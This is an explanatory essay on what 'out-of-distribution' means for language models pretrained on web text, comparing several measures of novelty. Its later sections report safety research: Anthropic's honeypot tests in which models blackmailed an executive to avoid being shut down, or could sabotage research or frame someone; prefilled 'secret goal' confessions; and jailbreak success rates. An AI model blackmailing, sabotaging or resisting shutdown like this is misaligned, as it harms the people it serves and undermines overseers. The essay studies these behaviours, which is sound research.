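# What counts as out-of-distribution for models pretrained on internet text

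## Why the question is hard for language models

In machine learning, an input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data a system was trained on. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution gives the probability of each possible example. Much of machine learning theory assumes that the examples a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. When they don't, a system that passed every test can fail badly, with serious consequences in a car or a hospital.

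Researchers now apply the term "out-of-distribution" to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, where it is much harder to define. These models learn from trillions of words, mostly from the web and books, including game theory, ethics puzzles and a great deal of science fiction. It is unclear whether any game, dilemma or imagined world is still unlike the training data, and in what sense. Some of the evidence about how safe these models are depends on the answer.

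### The ordinary meaning

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs of dogs labeled by breed, and then someone gives it a photograph of a cat. The classifier can output only dog breed names, so every possible answer is wrong.

Suppose a model learns a function from examples in which the input x is always positive and the output equals x. Both y = x and y = |x| fit those examples perfectly. At x = −3, the first rule gives −3 and the second gives 3, and no number of positive examples can show which rule is correct. The model's output for a negative number depends on which rule it learned.

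*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook definition, which covers both cases. Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. The data a system receives in use are in distribution when P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out of distribution otherwise. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it comes in two kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, so P(X) differs and P(Y | X) does not. For example, a classifier trained on dogs on grass faces a covariate shift when it is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, P(Y | X) itself changes, often because a new category has appeared, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is shown a fox. By these definitions, the cat among the dog breeds is a semantic shift, while the negative number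 is a covariate shift because the true function has not changed.

The definition also explains why out-of-distribution inputs cause failures. Training lowers the average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the right answer and L is the penalty for the difference. As n grows, this average approaches the expected error in use, provided that the training examples and the examples met in use come from the same distribution. Otherwise, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error in use.

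The definition compares two distributions, so it doesn't say whether a single input is out of distribution. To call one photograph or prompt out of distribution, a researcher also needs a way to measure its distance from the training data. This problem is easy to miss with dogs and cats, because everyone can agree at a glance on whether a photograph fits the training data.

### How a language model learns

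A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that did come next more probable, by lowering the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). This is called next-token prediction, and the training text is called the pretraining corpus. Four of the K2-Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Software generated about 10 trillion tokens of the project's pretraining data.

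In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that reliably predicting how a worked solution to 347 × 28 continues requires some grasp of multiplication. Likewise, to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to predict how all kinds of characters behave, including fictional AIs. A model's pretraining prior is the behaviour it predicts for a character in a given situation, before any later training changes that prediction.

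A pretrained model continues documents, and post-training is all the later training that turns it into the assistant developers want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the main methods in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good replies to users. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they don't. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model behave well, for instance by refusing to help with a crime.

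Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Olmo 3, an open model family, and 45 billion post-training tokens, which is less than one per cent as many. Post-training still has a disproportionate effect on behaviour, because it is where the model learns to act as an assistant.

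### The fnurzle

The forum writer eggsyntax asked what the equivalent of the cat would be for a language model. The model's vocabulary is fixed and it has seen nearly all of it in training, so the novelty would have to lie in the arrangement of tokens. The obvious proposal is that a text is out of distribution if it never occurred in training.

To test the proposal, eggsyntax invented the word "fnurzle" for a pink, round, noisy, corrugated, sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, then asked a model what would happen if somebody standing in a living room let go of one. The model sensibly replied that it would probably shatter on the floor, perhaps noisily, and that the pieces might scatter or roll, although the training data almost certainly contained no passage about dropping such an object. A sceptic could make such a passage even less likely by adding more adjectives to the definition.

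Checking whether a text appeared in the training data is a weak test of whether it is out-of-distribution. If a writer has just ten reasonable choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of twenty tokens. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens contains at most 22 trillion passages of that length, so the possible passages outnumber those in the corpus by more than four million to one. Nearly every paragraph a user types is new in this sense. Language models work anyway, so this kind of novelty isn't enough to make them fail.

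Eggsyntax suggested 1,700 repetitions of the word "transom" followed by a question mark, or the garbled strings that attackers use to get past a model's safeguards, as examples of out-of-distribution input. Most people would accept both, but neither example settles the harder question of whether ordinary, meaningful language is ever out of distribution.

One commenter on the post tried to settle it by looking at failures. In the commenter's thought experiment, the only way to defuse a nuclear bomb in Manhattan is to shout a racial slur. GPT-3.5, an early chat model from OpenAI, answered that it was better to let the bomb go off. The commenter concluded that this case must be out of distribution, since the model gave reasonable answers in normal circumstances. This reasoning is circular. If failure is what makes an input out of distribution, nobody can use novelty to predict failure. We would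 also learn little from good behaviour in a new setting, because that behaviour would be a reason to call the setting familiar.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reported "little consensus on the formal definition" of out-of-distribution examples before chat assistants became common. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text as blurry for models with web-scale training data. Researchers often respond by studying simpler settings where the boundary is sharp. For example, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Modeling* defines each of its artificial languages as the set of strings that obey several rules, so any prompt that breaks a rule is out of distribution.

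*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses spelling errors to study distribution shift in a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The experimenters misspelt a share of the words in each story, with one error per word, and varied that share to control the size of the shift. Misspelt words are almost certainly new to this model, but the same stories would be ordinary input for a model trained on web text, which contains millions of misspellings. The experiment is clear because the training data is fully known, which is rarely the case for outsiders studying the leading commercial models.

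### Why researchers want new settings

The definition of out-of-distribution matters because safety researchers rely on new settings as a source of evidence. They want to know a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, including ones it has not yet encountered. But they can observe only its behaviour, which developers have trained to look good in the settings the developers thought of.

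The essay *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* on the If Anyone Builds It website compares an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose odd drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under typical conditions. Both act helpfully under those conditions, so the essay argues that telling them apart requires looking at edge cases and at strange, high-pressure environments.

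This is the same problem as with y = x and y = |x|, which both fit every example where x is positive. The two AIs behave alike in every ordinary conversation, so observing more of these conversations would not distinguish them.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum essay on how training shapes motives, describes the worry that models with different motives could behave the same way throughout training and then differently afterwards, when new options open up. A model might seek reward for its own sake, seek reward now to gain power later, or follow a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that an agent's past behaviour is only a partial guide to what it will do in a new environment. This holds even if an observer assumes that the agent is competent and chooses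 optimally, because different internal pictures of the world can lead to the same past choices. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a behavioural test measures conduct only under the test's own conditions.

Training a model on scenarios similar to a safety test can make the test less able to detect bad behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) found that such training reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate audits.

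The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the hardest part of the problem is a case nobody can safely test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he considers an AI with a real chance of escaping human control. Developers cannot stage that situation, so they have to rely on good behaviour carrying over from safe inputs to dangerous ones. Carlsmith does not think such inferences are hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. He also notes that researchers can run an AI through an enormous variety of safe situations, quickly and cheaply, which no psychologist can do with a person. But variety helps only if some of the situations differ from training in a way that bears on the dangerous case.

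A setting can look very strange without being new to a model pretrained on internet text. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, what made it different from other assistants, and began its reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of the runaway AI in discussions of AI takeover. They judged it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged such a goal, and much more likely that the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining data. An assistant is seldom halfway through a confession in an ordinary conversation, but the scene resembles the stories about treacherous machines that the model was trained on, so the reply is weak evidence of a secret goal.

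### Three questions

Whether a setting is new for a language model depends on how novelty is measured, and a yes or no answer leaves out how far the setting is from the training data and on which dimensions. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, illustrates this with forks. If a network has learned from forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is technically new but lies between training examples. A six-tined fork is outside the range on one dimension. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far outside it on several. The essay places the step from training a chatbot to trusting it to run the world in that last group. The dimensions are easy to list for forks but not for a prompt about loyalty or deceit, and which prompts count as far from the training data can depend on the measure used.

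The second question is which training data to measure newness against. That data is called the reference data. The misspelt story is new relative to TinyStories but not relative to the web. Similarly, the paperclip confession was probably unlike anything in Claude's post-training data but much like something in its pretraining corpus.

The third question is whether the novelty lies in the wording or in the structure. "Fnurzle" is a new word, but the problem is what happens to a glass object when somebody drops it, which appears many times in any model's training data. Surface novelty means new names, wording, setting or format around an unchanged problem. Structural novelty is a new pattern of relations among the parts of a situation, such as who can do what, who gains and what is at stake. Surface novelty is easy to produce by making up a word, but it is much less certain how much structural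 novelty remains for a model trained on so much of what people have written about games, duties and imaginary worlds.

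## Ways to measure distance from training data

A researcher could call a text out of distribution for at least five reasons. The exact string may never have occurred in training. The text may have zero probability, or a probability that is low but not zero. The model's internal representation of it may be far from its representations of training texts. Or the model may get it wrong.

Three inputs make these criteria easier to compare. The first two, from eggsyntax's post, are the question about dropping a fnurzle and the word "transom" repeated 1,700 times with a question mark at the end. The third is an altered version of an old puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and cannot leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. In the usual version, the boat holds the farmer and one item, and the shortest solution takes seven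 crossings. In the altered version, the boat holds all of them, so one crossing is enough. Most readers would call the fnurzle question new but easy, the transom string bizarre, and the altered puzzle familiar-looking but easy to get wrong. A useful measure should reflect at least some of those differences.

### Strings that never occurred in training

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens, so a corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains at most one in 10⁸¹ of them. Even with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ possible passages of that length, far more than the corpus could contain.

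Nearly all of those 10⁹⁴ strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to ask how long a sensible text must be before it is likely to be new. If a writer has k reasonable choices at each step, there are kⁿ sensible texts of n tokens. That number equals N, the number of passages in the corpus, when n = log N / log k. For N = 10¹³, this length is 13 tokens with ten choices per step and about 27 with three, which is still a single sentence. Most sensible texts longer than this are new unless somebody copied them.

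By this criterion, the fnurzle question and the altered puzzle are almost certainly out of distribution, and the transom string very probably is too. But so is an ordinary email about a late delivery, which means the criterion doesn't exclude the ordinary text that people would want it to exclude.

Exact matching has one good use, which is to detect copying. Licences, famous quotations and popular riddles recur word for word across the web, and a model can reproduce the answer to an exam question that appeared in its training data. An exact match is good evidence that a test question is not new, but failing to find one is only very weak evidence that the question is new.

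Some researchers count near matches instead of exact ones. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, estimates how much one of its image sets overlaps in meaning with the training corpora of open-source models. It reports, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of such models, and on that basis treats the images as out of distribution. Other researchers with the training data can check such a claim, but the overlap figure depends on how they decide whether two images mean the same thing.

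### Texts outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of examples to which it gives a probability above zero. An input outside the support of the training distribution seems the clearest case of an out-of-distribution input, and a theorem in Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains why this matters. Suppose that a set A of inputs has probability zero in training but positive probability in use, and that two problems have the same right answers outside A and opposite ones on A. Both problems produce identical training data, so a learner arrives at the same rule for both, and on A that rule must be wrong for at least one of them. In the example of y = x and y = |x|, A is the set of negative numbers, where the two functions give opposite answers.

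The trouble is that a language model's own distribution leaves nothing out. The last step of its computation gives each token i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is always positive, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If each of 1,700 tokens had a one-in-a-million chance, the text would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰²⁰⁰. As Zhao puts it, the probabilities of whole sequences can be "astronomically small" even though those of single tokens usually aren't zero.

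The model's probabilities are only estimates, and the theorem concerns the process that produced the training text. But nobody can determine the support of that process from a corpus. A text missing from 10¹³ tokens could have a true probability of zero or one in 10²⁰. The web is also a mixture of many sources, so it gives positive probability to anything that any one of them could produce. People do post invented words, altered riddles and the same word hundreds of times.

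The same difficulty arises with images. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider two standard image collections, one of small photographs of objects and one of house numbers. The two presumably have no possible image in common, but adding any Gaussian noise to either collection gives every possible image a positive density, so their supports then overlap.

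By this criterion, no text is out of distribution, including the three inputs. The theorem is still useful for artificial tasks in which the experimenter chooses the support. For web text, it serves mainly as a warning that training cannot determine what a model does where it had no examples to learn from.

### Improbable texts

A probability of 10⁻¹⁰²⁰⁰ is no more useful to a learner than a probability of zero, so we could set a threshold and call a text out of distribution when its probability falls below it. Long texts are nearly always less probable than short ones, so a fair comparison uses the average of −log p per token, which is the quantity pretraining lowers. With base-2 logarithms, this average measures the text's surprise in bits per token. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 has a surprise of about ten.

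Average surprisal per token can fail to flag highly repetitive text. Once a model has processed "transom" a few dozen times, it gives nearly all its probability to another "transom". Suppose a string repeats the word 1,700 times and ends with a question mark. If the first ten repetitions have a total surprisal of 60 bits, each of the remaining 1,690 has a probability of 0.999, and the question mark has a surprisal of 15 bits, the average is about 0.05 bits per token. Ordinary prose, at three bits per token, would average about sixty times as much. A detector that flags only low-probability text would therefore treat the string as in-distribution.

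A biased coin illustrates the problem. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But about 17 trillion sequences have exactly 90 heads, so the chance of getting one of them is 13%, while the chance of getting all heads is about 1 in 38,000. A run of 100 heads would therefore be a reason to suspect a different coin, even though it is the most probable single sequence.

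Information theory has a name for the sequences we should expect. A typical set contains the sequences whose average surprise is close to the average for the whole distribution. In symbols, a sequence of N independent draws is typical when

| H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) | ≤ ε

where H = −E[log p(X)] is the entropy, or expected surprise, and ε is a small tolerance. As N grows, nearly all the probability falls inside this set. The coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, and 100 heads cost only 0.15 bits per toss, so that sequence is not typical. A typicality test rejects inputs that are too predictable as well as those that are too surprising. It would reject the transom string.

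It would do less well with the other two inputs. The fnurzle question contains several dozen ordinary words and one strange one, which splits into a few improbable tokens, so its average surprise is probably close to normal. The altered puzzle repeats a riddle that appears many times in the training data, so most of its tokens are highly predictable, and the changed condition is a few common words that barely affect the average. If the test rejected the altered puzzle, it would be for being too predictable, and it would reject the original too.

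Averages can also hide the few tokens that make a text unusual. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) compared answers in training datasets with models' own answers to the same problems, and found that a small number of outlying tokens determined whether an answer fitted a model's distribution. Grammar fixes most of the words, so differences in style show up in a few places, such as conjunctions and transitions. Measuring individual tokens might therefore detect differences that an average misses. However, "the boat has room for all of them" contains no unlikely word. It is unusual only in the context of the puzzle, and a model that has learned the puzzle thoroughly may or may not register the difference.

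### Probability depends on the description

Le Lan and Dinh showed that using low probability to identify outliers would be unreliable even with a perfect model. When data are continuous, a model gives each point a probability density, and densities change with the way the data are described. Earlier researchers had noticed that image models trained on one collection failed to identify pictures from a very different collection as outliers, and many had blamed imperfect probability estimates.

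If f is a reversible change of description, such as from inches to centimetres, the density of a point after the change is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) · |∂f/∂x|⁻¹

The last factor corrects for stretching, because density falls where the new description spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For data with several dimensions, this factor uses a determinant.

Suppose a workshop makes wooden cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres, and the density of edge length x is x/4. The smallest cube then has a density of 0.25 and the largest 0.75, so the smallest looks like the outlier. If we measure the same cubes by face area, x², we divide each density by 2x, and both come out at 0.125. If we measure them by volume, x³, we divide the original densities by 3x² instead. The smallest cube then has a density of 0.083 and the largest 0.028, so the largest looks like the outlier.

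Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change in how the data is represented can alter almost any ranking of points by density. For any well-behaved density, one such change gives every point the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell points apart. Another gives the points any positive densities chosen in advance. In two or more dimensions, a change of representation can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

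They also built an example in which density methods fail without anyone deliberately causing the failure. They generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black, with a few in white and a few in a single dark grey, and arranged them as a picture. To a viewer, the white pixels are the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels are, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density method picks out the grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice.

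Text is made of discrete tokens, so it has probabilities rather than densities, and the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that we still have to make a similar choice about which inputs count as the same. Tokenization and the choice of language both affect the answer. If a question can be worded in a thousand equally likely ways, each wording is a thousandth as probable as the question. The exact fnurzle text has a minute probability, but the event "somebody asks what happens to a dropped glass object" is common, so whether the input counts as rare depends on how finely we sort texts.

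A density ratio is a partial remedy for the way density depends on how the data are described. It divides a point's density under the ordinary distribution by its density under a background distribution, which represents what unusual inputs would look like. Changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. However, a researcher has to specify in advance what an unusual input looks like. This is quite feasible for spam or garbled text, but for a new kind of moral dilemma it requires already knowing much of what the measure was meant to find out.

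### Distance inside the model

A model processes text by converting it into long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each token has 4,096 activations after every layer. We can treat each list as a point in space and measure its distance from the points that training texts produce. This approach is attractive because models tend to place inputs with related meanings near each other, so rewording should matter less.

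One way to define "inside the training data" is by the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and outside if there are fewer. For d = 100, the formula gives about 10¹³ points, roughly the number of tokens in a large corpus. For d = 4,096, it gives about 10⁶¹³.

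The same happened with real images. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses to represent each picture. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images with ten numbers, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. These test images came from the same source as the training images, and such networks classify them well. So if lying outside the hull makes an input out of distribution, almost every input is out of distribution, with little harm to classification accuracy.

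Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had measured in the wrong space. If training points sit at the two ends of a curved line and test points lie along it, the test points are between the training points by position on the curve. On the flat page, though, they are outside the hull, which is the straight segment joining the ends. Bonnasse-Gahot took small image classifiers with 128 numbers in their last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress those numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull.

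One weakness of this reply is that reducing the number of dimensions can make outlying points look as though they are inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already shown this with the corners of a cube in many dimensions. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions hide this. Bonnasse-Gahot's eight dimensions keep what a network needs to sort images into ten categories, but may lose whatever makes an image unusual in other ways. Still, the two sides agree on more than it seems, since Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was a poor guide to accuracy and that closeness to individual training points was a better one.

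### Nearest neighbours and what they explain

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how similar test images are to CLIP's training data. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions, and its open version was trained on LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP does well on test sets that researchers call out of distribution, such as sketches of the objects in ImageNet. These sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but the web contains many sketches. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training images.

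One study matched each sketch to the most similar image in LAION-400M, measuring similarity with CLIP's own representation. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close neighbour and 69% on sketches with a duplicate. One possible explanation is that CLIP succeeds because its training data included very similar images.

They then checked this by retraining CLIP on LAION without the images that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set was. This left the sketches as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's. The new models lost only a little accuracy, so close neighbours explained only a small part of CLIP's success, even though similarity to the training data predicted which sketches it would get right.

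In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) studied models such as CLIP that are trained further (fine-tuned) on some kinds of picture and tested on another kind, such as images from wildlife cameras. A test image's similarity to the nearest pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly. Its "alignment score", which measures how close the model places the image to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy very well. Accuracy was almost zero for some images with low scores and almost perfect for those with high scores.

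They used the score to divide five standard benchmarks into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" images, with the boundary at 0.21. They discarded images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the image often contained the label as text. Every method they tried did poorly on the out-of-pretraining images, but on the in-pretraining images some methods beat a model trained on the target kind of image.

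The names of the two groups are misleading. An image counts as out-of-pretraining when the pretrained model fails to connect it with its label, even though the model may have been trained on thousands of similar images. Teterwak and colleagues set the boundary where accuracy began to climb, a choice they call somewhat subjective. The split supports a substantial finding, that fine-tuning seldom repairs what pretraining failed to teach, but it does not show that the failures happen because the images are unlike the pretraining data.

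### Counting the features a text activates

*At the Edge of Understanding* applies internal distance to language models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features". If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds x as Dz. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild familiar activations accurately from few features. Activations from an unfamiliar input should then need more features or be rebuilt less accurately.

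*At the Edge of Understanding* combines the two signs in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, s is the median error on training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. The score is high when a text activates rare features strongly or when the dictionary describes it poorly.

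The main experiment used a model with 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories. Misspelling every word in the stories activated nearly 30% more features in one of the model's middle layers. The mean energy score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with half of the words misspelt. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4. By this measure, correctly spelt Shakespeare is further from clean children's stories than the misspelt stories are. This ranking seems reasonable, and counting unseen strings could not have produced it.

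The energy score can also help select training data. When the experimenters trained the model further on misspelt stories, using those with high scores led to a final error up to 3% lower than using the same number with low scores. Choosing stories by the model's uncertainty about the next token gave almost no such benefit.

The separation was less clear in larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, clean stories averaged 771.8 and stories with 80% of words misspelt averaged 858.9, but the two groups overlapped more than in the small model. This fits the fact that web text contains many misspellings. Misspellings still lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Errors in 5% of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, from 91.3% to 86.5%. Llama and GPT-4o mini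 also lost accuracy on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions from the training data, so a failure to recall memorised questions cannot fully explain the drops. The drops also fit poorly with the idea that models fail only on kinds of text absent from their training data.

Experimenters compared the energy score with entropy and Mahalanobis distance on the same texts. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the centre of the training activations, in units of their spread. The first three rows below give correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The other rows give the chance that a measure ranks a misspelt story as stranger than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

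| | 20% of words misspelt | 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and entropy | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Energy and Mahalanobis | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Entropy and Mahalanobis | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Energy, telling misspelt from clean | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Entropy, telling misspelt from clean | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, telling misspelt from clean | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The measures broadly agree when text differs greatly from the training data, but when the difference is modest they hardly agree at all on which texts are unusual, even for a model whose training data is fully known. A new game or dilemma written in plain English is likely to differ only modestly, so a researcher who reports one measure could reach a different conclusion with another.

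The altered river puzzle is a hard case for any of these measures. It shares nearly all its words with the original, so a model probably represents the two texts in nearly the same way. The nearest training text is then the original puzzle, whose answer is wrong for the altered version. A short distance is usually a reason to trust a model's answer, but here the model may make a mistake because the two puzzles are so close.

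### Whatever the model gets wrong

Measures of distance can miss the inputs that cause trouble, but it is circular to instead call an input out of distribution whenever the model fails on it, as the commenter who wrote about the bomb in Manhattan did. If the label means only "answered wrongly", it can't be used to predict or explain errors.

Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those a model gets wrong also gives strange results. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can solve the altered river puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next. The puzzle would move in and out of the distribution while the training data stayed the same. The definition also doesn't work for inputs with no right answer, such as 1,700 transoms and a question mark. People often disagree about the right answer to a moral dilemma, so two judges with different ethical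 views would disagree about what the training data contained.

Zhao distinguishes detection, which is recognising that an input is unfamiliar, from generalisation, which is answering it correctly. A medical classifier that declines every image from a new scanner may be excellent at detection but no use to a hospital that needs those images classified. A model can also handle an unfamiliar input well, as with the fnurzle, or give a confident wrong answer to one that looks familiar.

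A model's errors are informative when researchers measure novelty independently and then check whether the two are correlated. The jailbreak experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* shows how easily the reasoning can become circular. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and 46% succeeded. On average, successful prompts activated 10.2 of a group of 100 features, while unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. But the researchers had chosen those features because they correlated with success, so the gap cannot show that novelty causes jailbreaks to work. Successful prompts also activated more features overall, which is better evidence because that count doesn't depend on selecting features by outcome. A detector based on the number of extra features classified about 68% of the prompts correctly,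 which suggests a real but loose connection between unfamiliar activations and failure.

### Why none of these settles whether a game is new

The table shows how each criterion would likely classify the three inputs. The entries for typicality and internal distance are predictions, since those results depend on the model.

| Criterion | Fnurzle question | 1,700 transoms | Altered puzzle | Good for |
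|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen string | New | Very probably new | New | Finding copied test questions |
| Outside the support | Not new | Not new | Not new | Proving limits in artificial tasks |
| Low probability | Near normal | Not new | Not new | Catching garbled text |
| Typicality | Near normal | New | Near normal, or too familiar | Catching repetition as well |
| Internal distance | Fairly near | Far | Very near the original | Ranking inputs for one model and one measure |
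| Failure | Not new if answered well | No right answer | Varies by attempt | Finding weaknesses to investigate |

Any measure based on wording would rate two games as nearly identical if their descriptions differed by one digit, even if that digit changed how people should play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. If the 5 is changed to a 2, cooperating with a player who cooperates scores 3 and defecting only 2, so two players who trust each other have no reason to defect.

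The opposite case is just as easy to produce by keeping the original numbers but writing about two fishing fleets that can respect a quota or break it, with profits in place of points. Almost all the words change, but the game is the same. Measures of wording therefore put the changed game close and the unchanged game far away. Internal distance might do better if a model represents the payoffs and not just the vocabulary, but a researcher would have to show that for the particular model and layer. Compound divergence, which measures how differently two datasets combine the same parts, comes closer to what we want. But someone still has to decide what the parts of a game or dilemma are, and that choice can change the ranking, as the choice between edge length and volume did for the cubes.

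## New relative to which training data

An image classifier usually has one training set, so it is clear which data an "out of distribution" photograph differs from. A language model has at least two sets of training data, its pretraining corpus and its post-training data, so a claim that an input is out of distribution needs to specify which data it is being compared with.

The distinction matters most for safety training, because a situation can be common in the pretraining corpus but missing from the examples used to teach the model how to behave, or the reverse.

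| Pretraining corpus | Safety training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | A user in a chat asks for help with a burglary |
| Common | Absent | An AI agent reads that a manager will shut it down, and finds a secret it could use against him |
| Rare | Common | A garbled string that attackers use to get past safeguards, after developers have trained the model on thousands of them |
| Rare | Absent | A garbled string from a method of attack that somebody invented after training ended |

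The second row causes the most confusion because the situation is familiar relative to the corpus, which contains many stories about threatened machines and compromising secrets, but new relative to safety training. The corpus largely determines whether the model can interpret the situation and what it predicts a character will do next, while safety training determines whether it has learned to do something else.

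### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which models acting as agents, with tools such as email, sometimes harmed the people they worked for. In the best-known experiment, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe the model. The emails also reveal that Kyle is having an affair. The model has a goal, such as serving American interests, which it could no longer pursue after the wipe. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs. Models that did so often wrote in their reasoning that this might be blackmail, and then argued that the stakes justified it.

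This kind of test, called a honeypot, tempts a model to misbehave. Two other honeypots gave the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues studied where the behaviour came from and how to remove it, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it described the test in public, so their pretraining data didn't include the story about Kyle, though it presumably included a great deal about blackmail and about AIs that resist being switched off. But nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, which puts the test in the second row of the table.

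The test's place in the table can change. Anthropic's posts about the test are now on the web, so the training data for a model pretrained today may include detailed descriptions of the scene.

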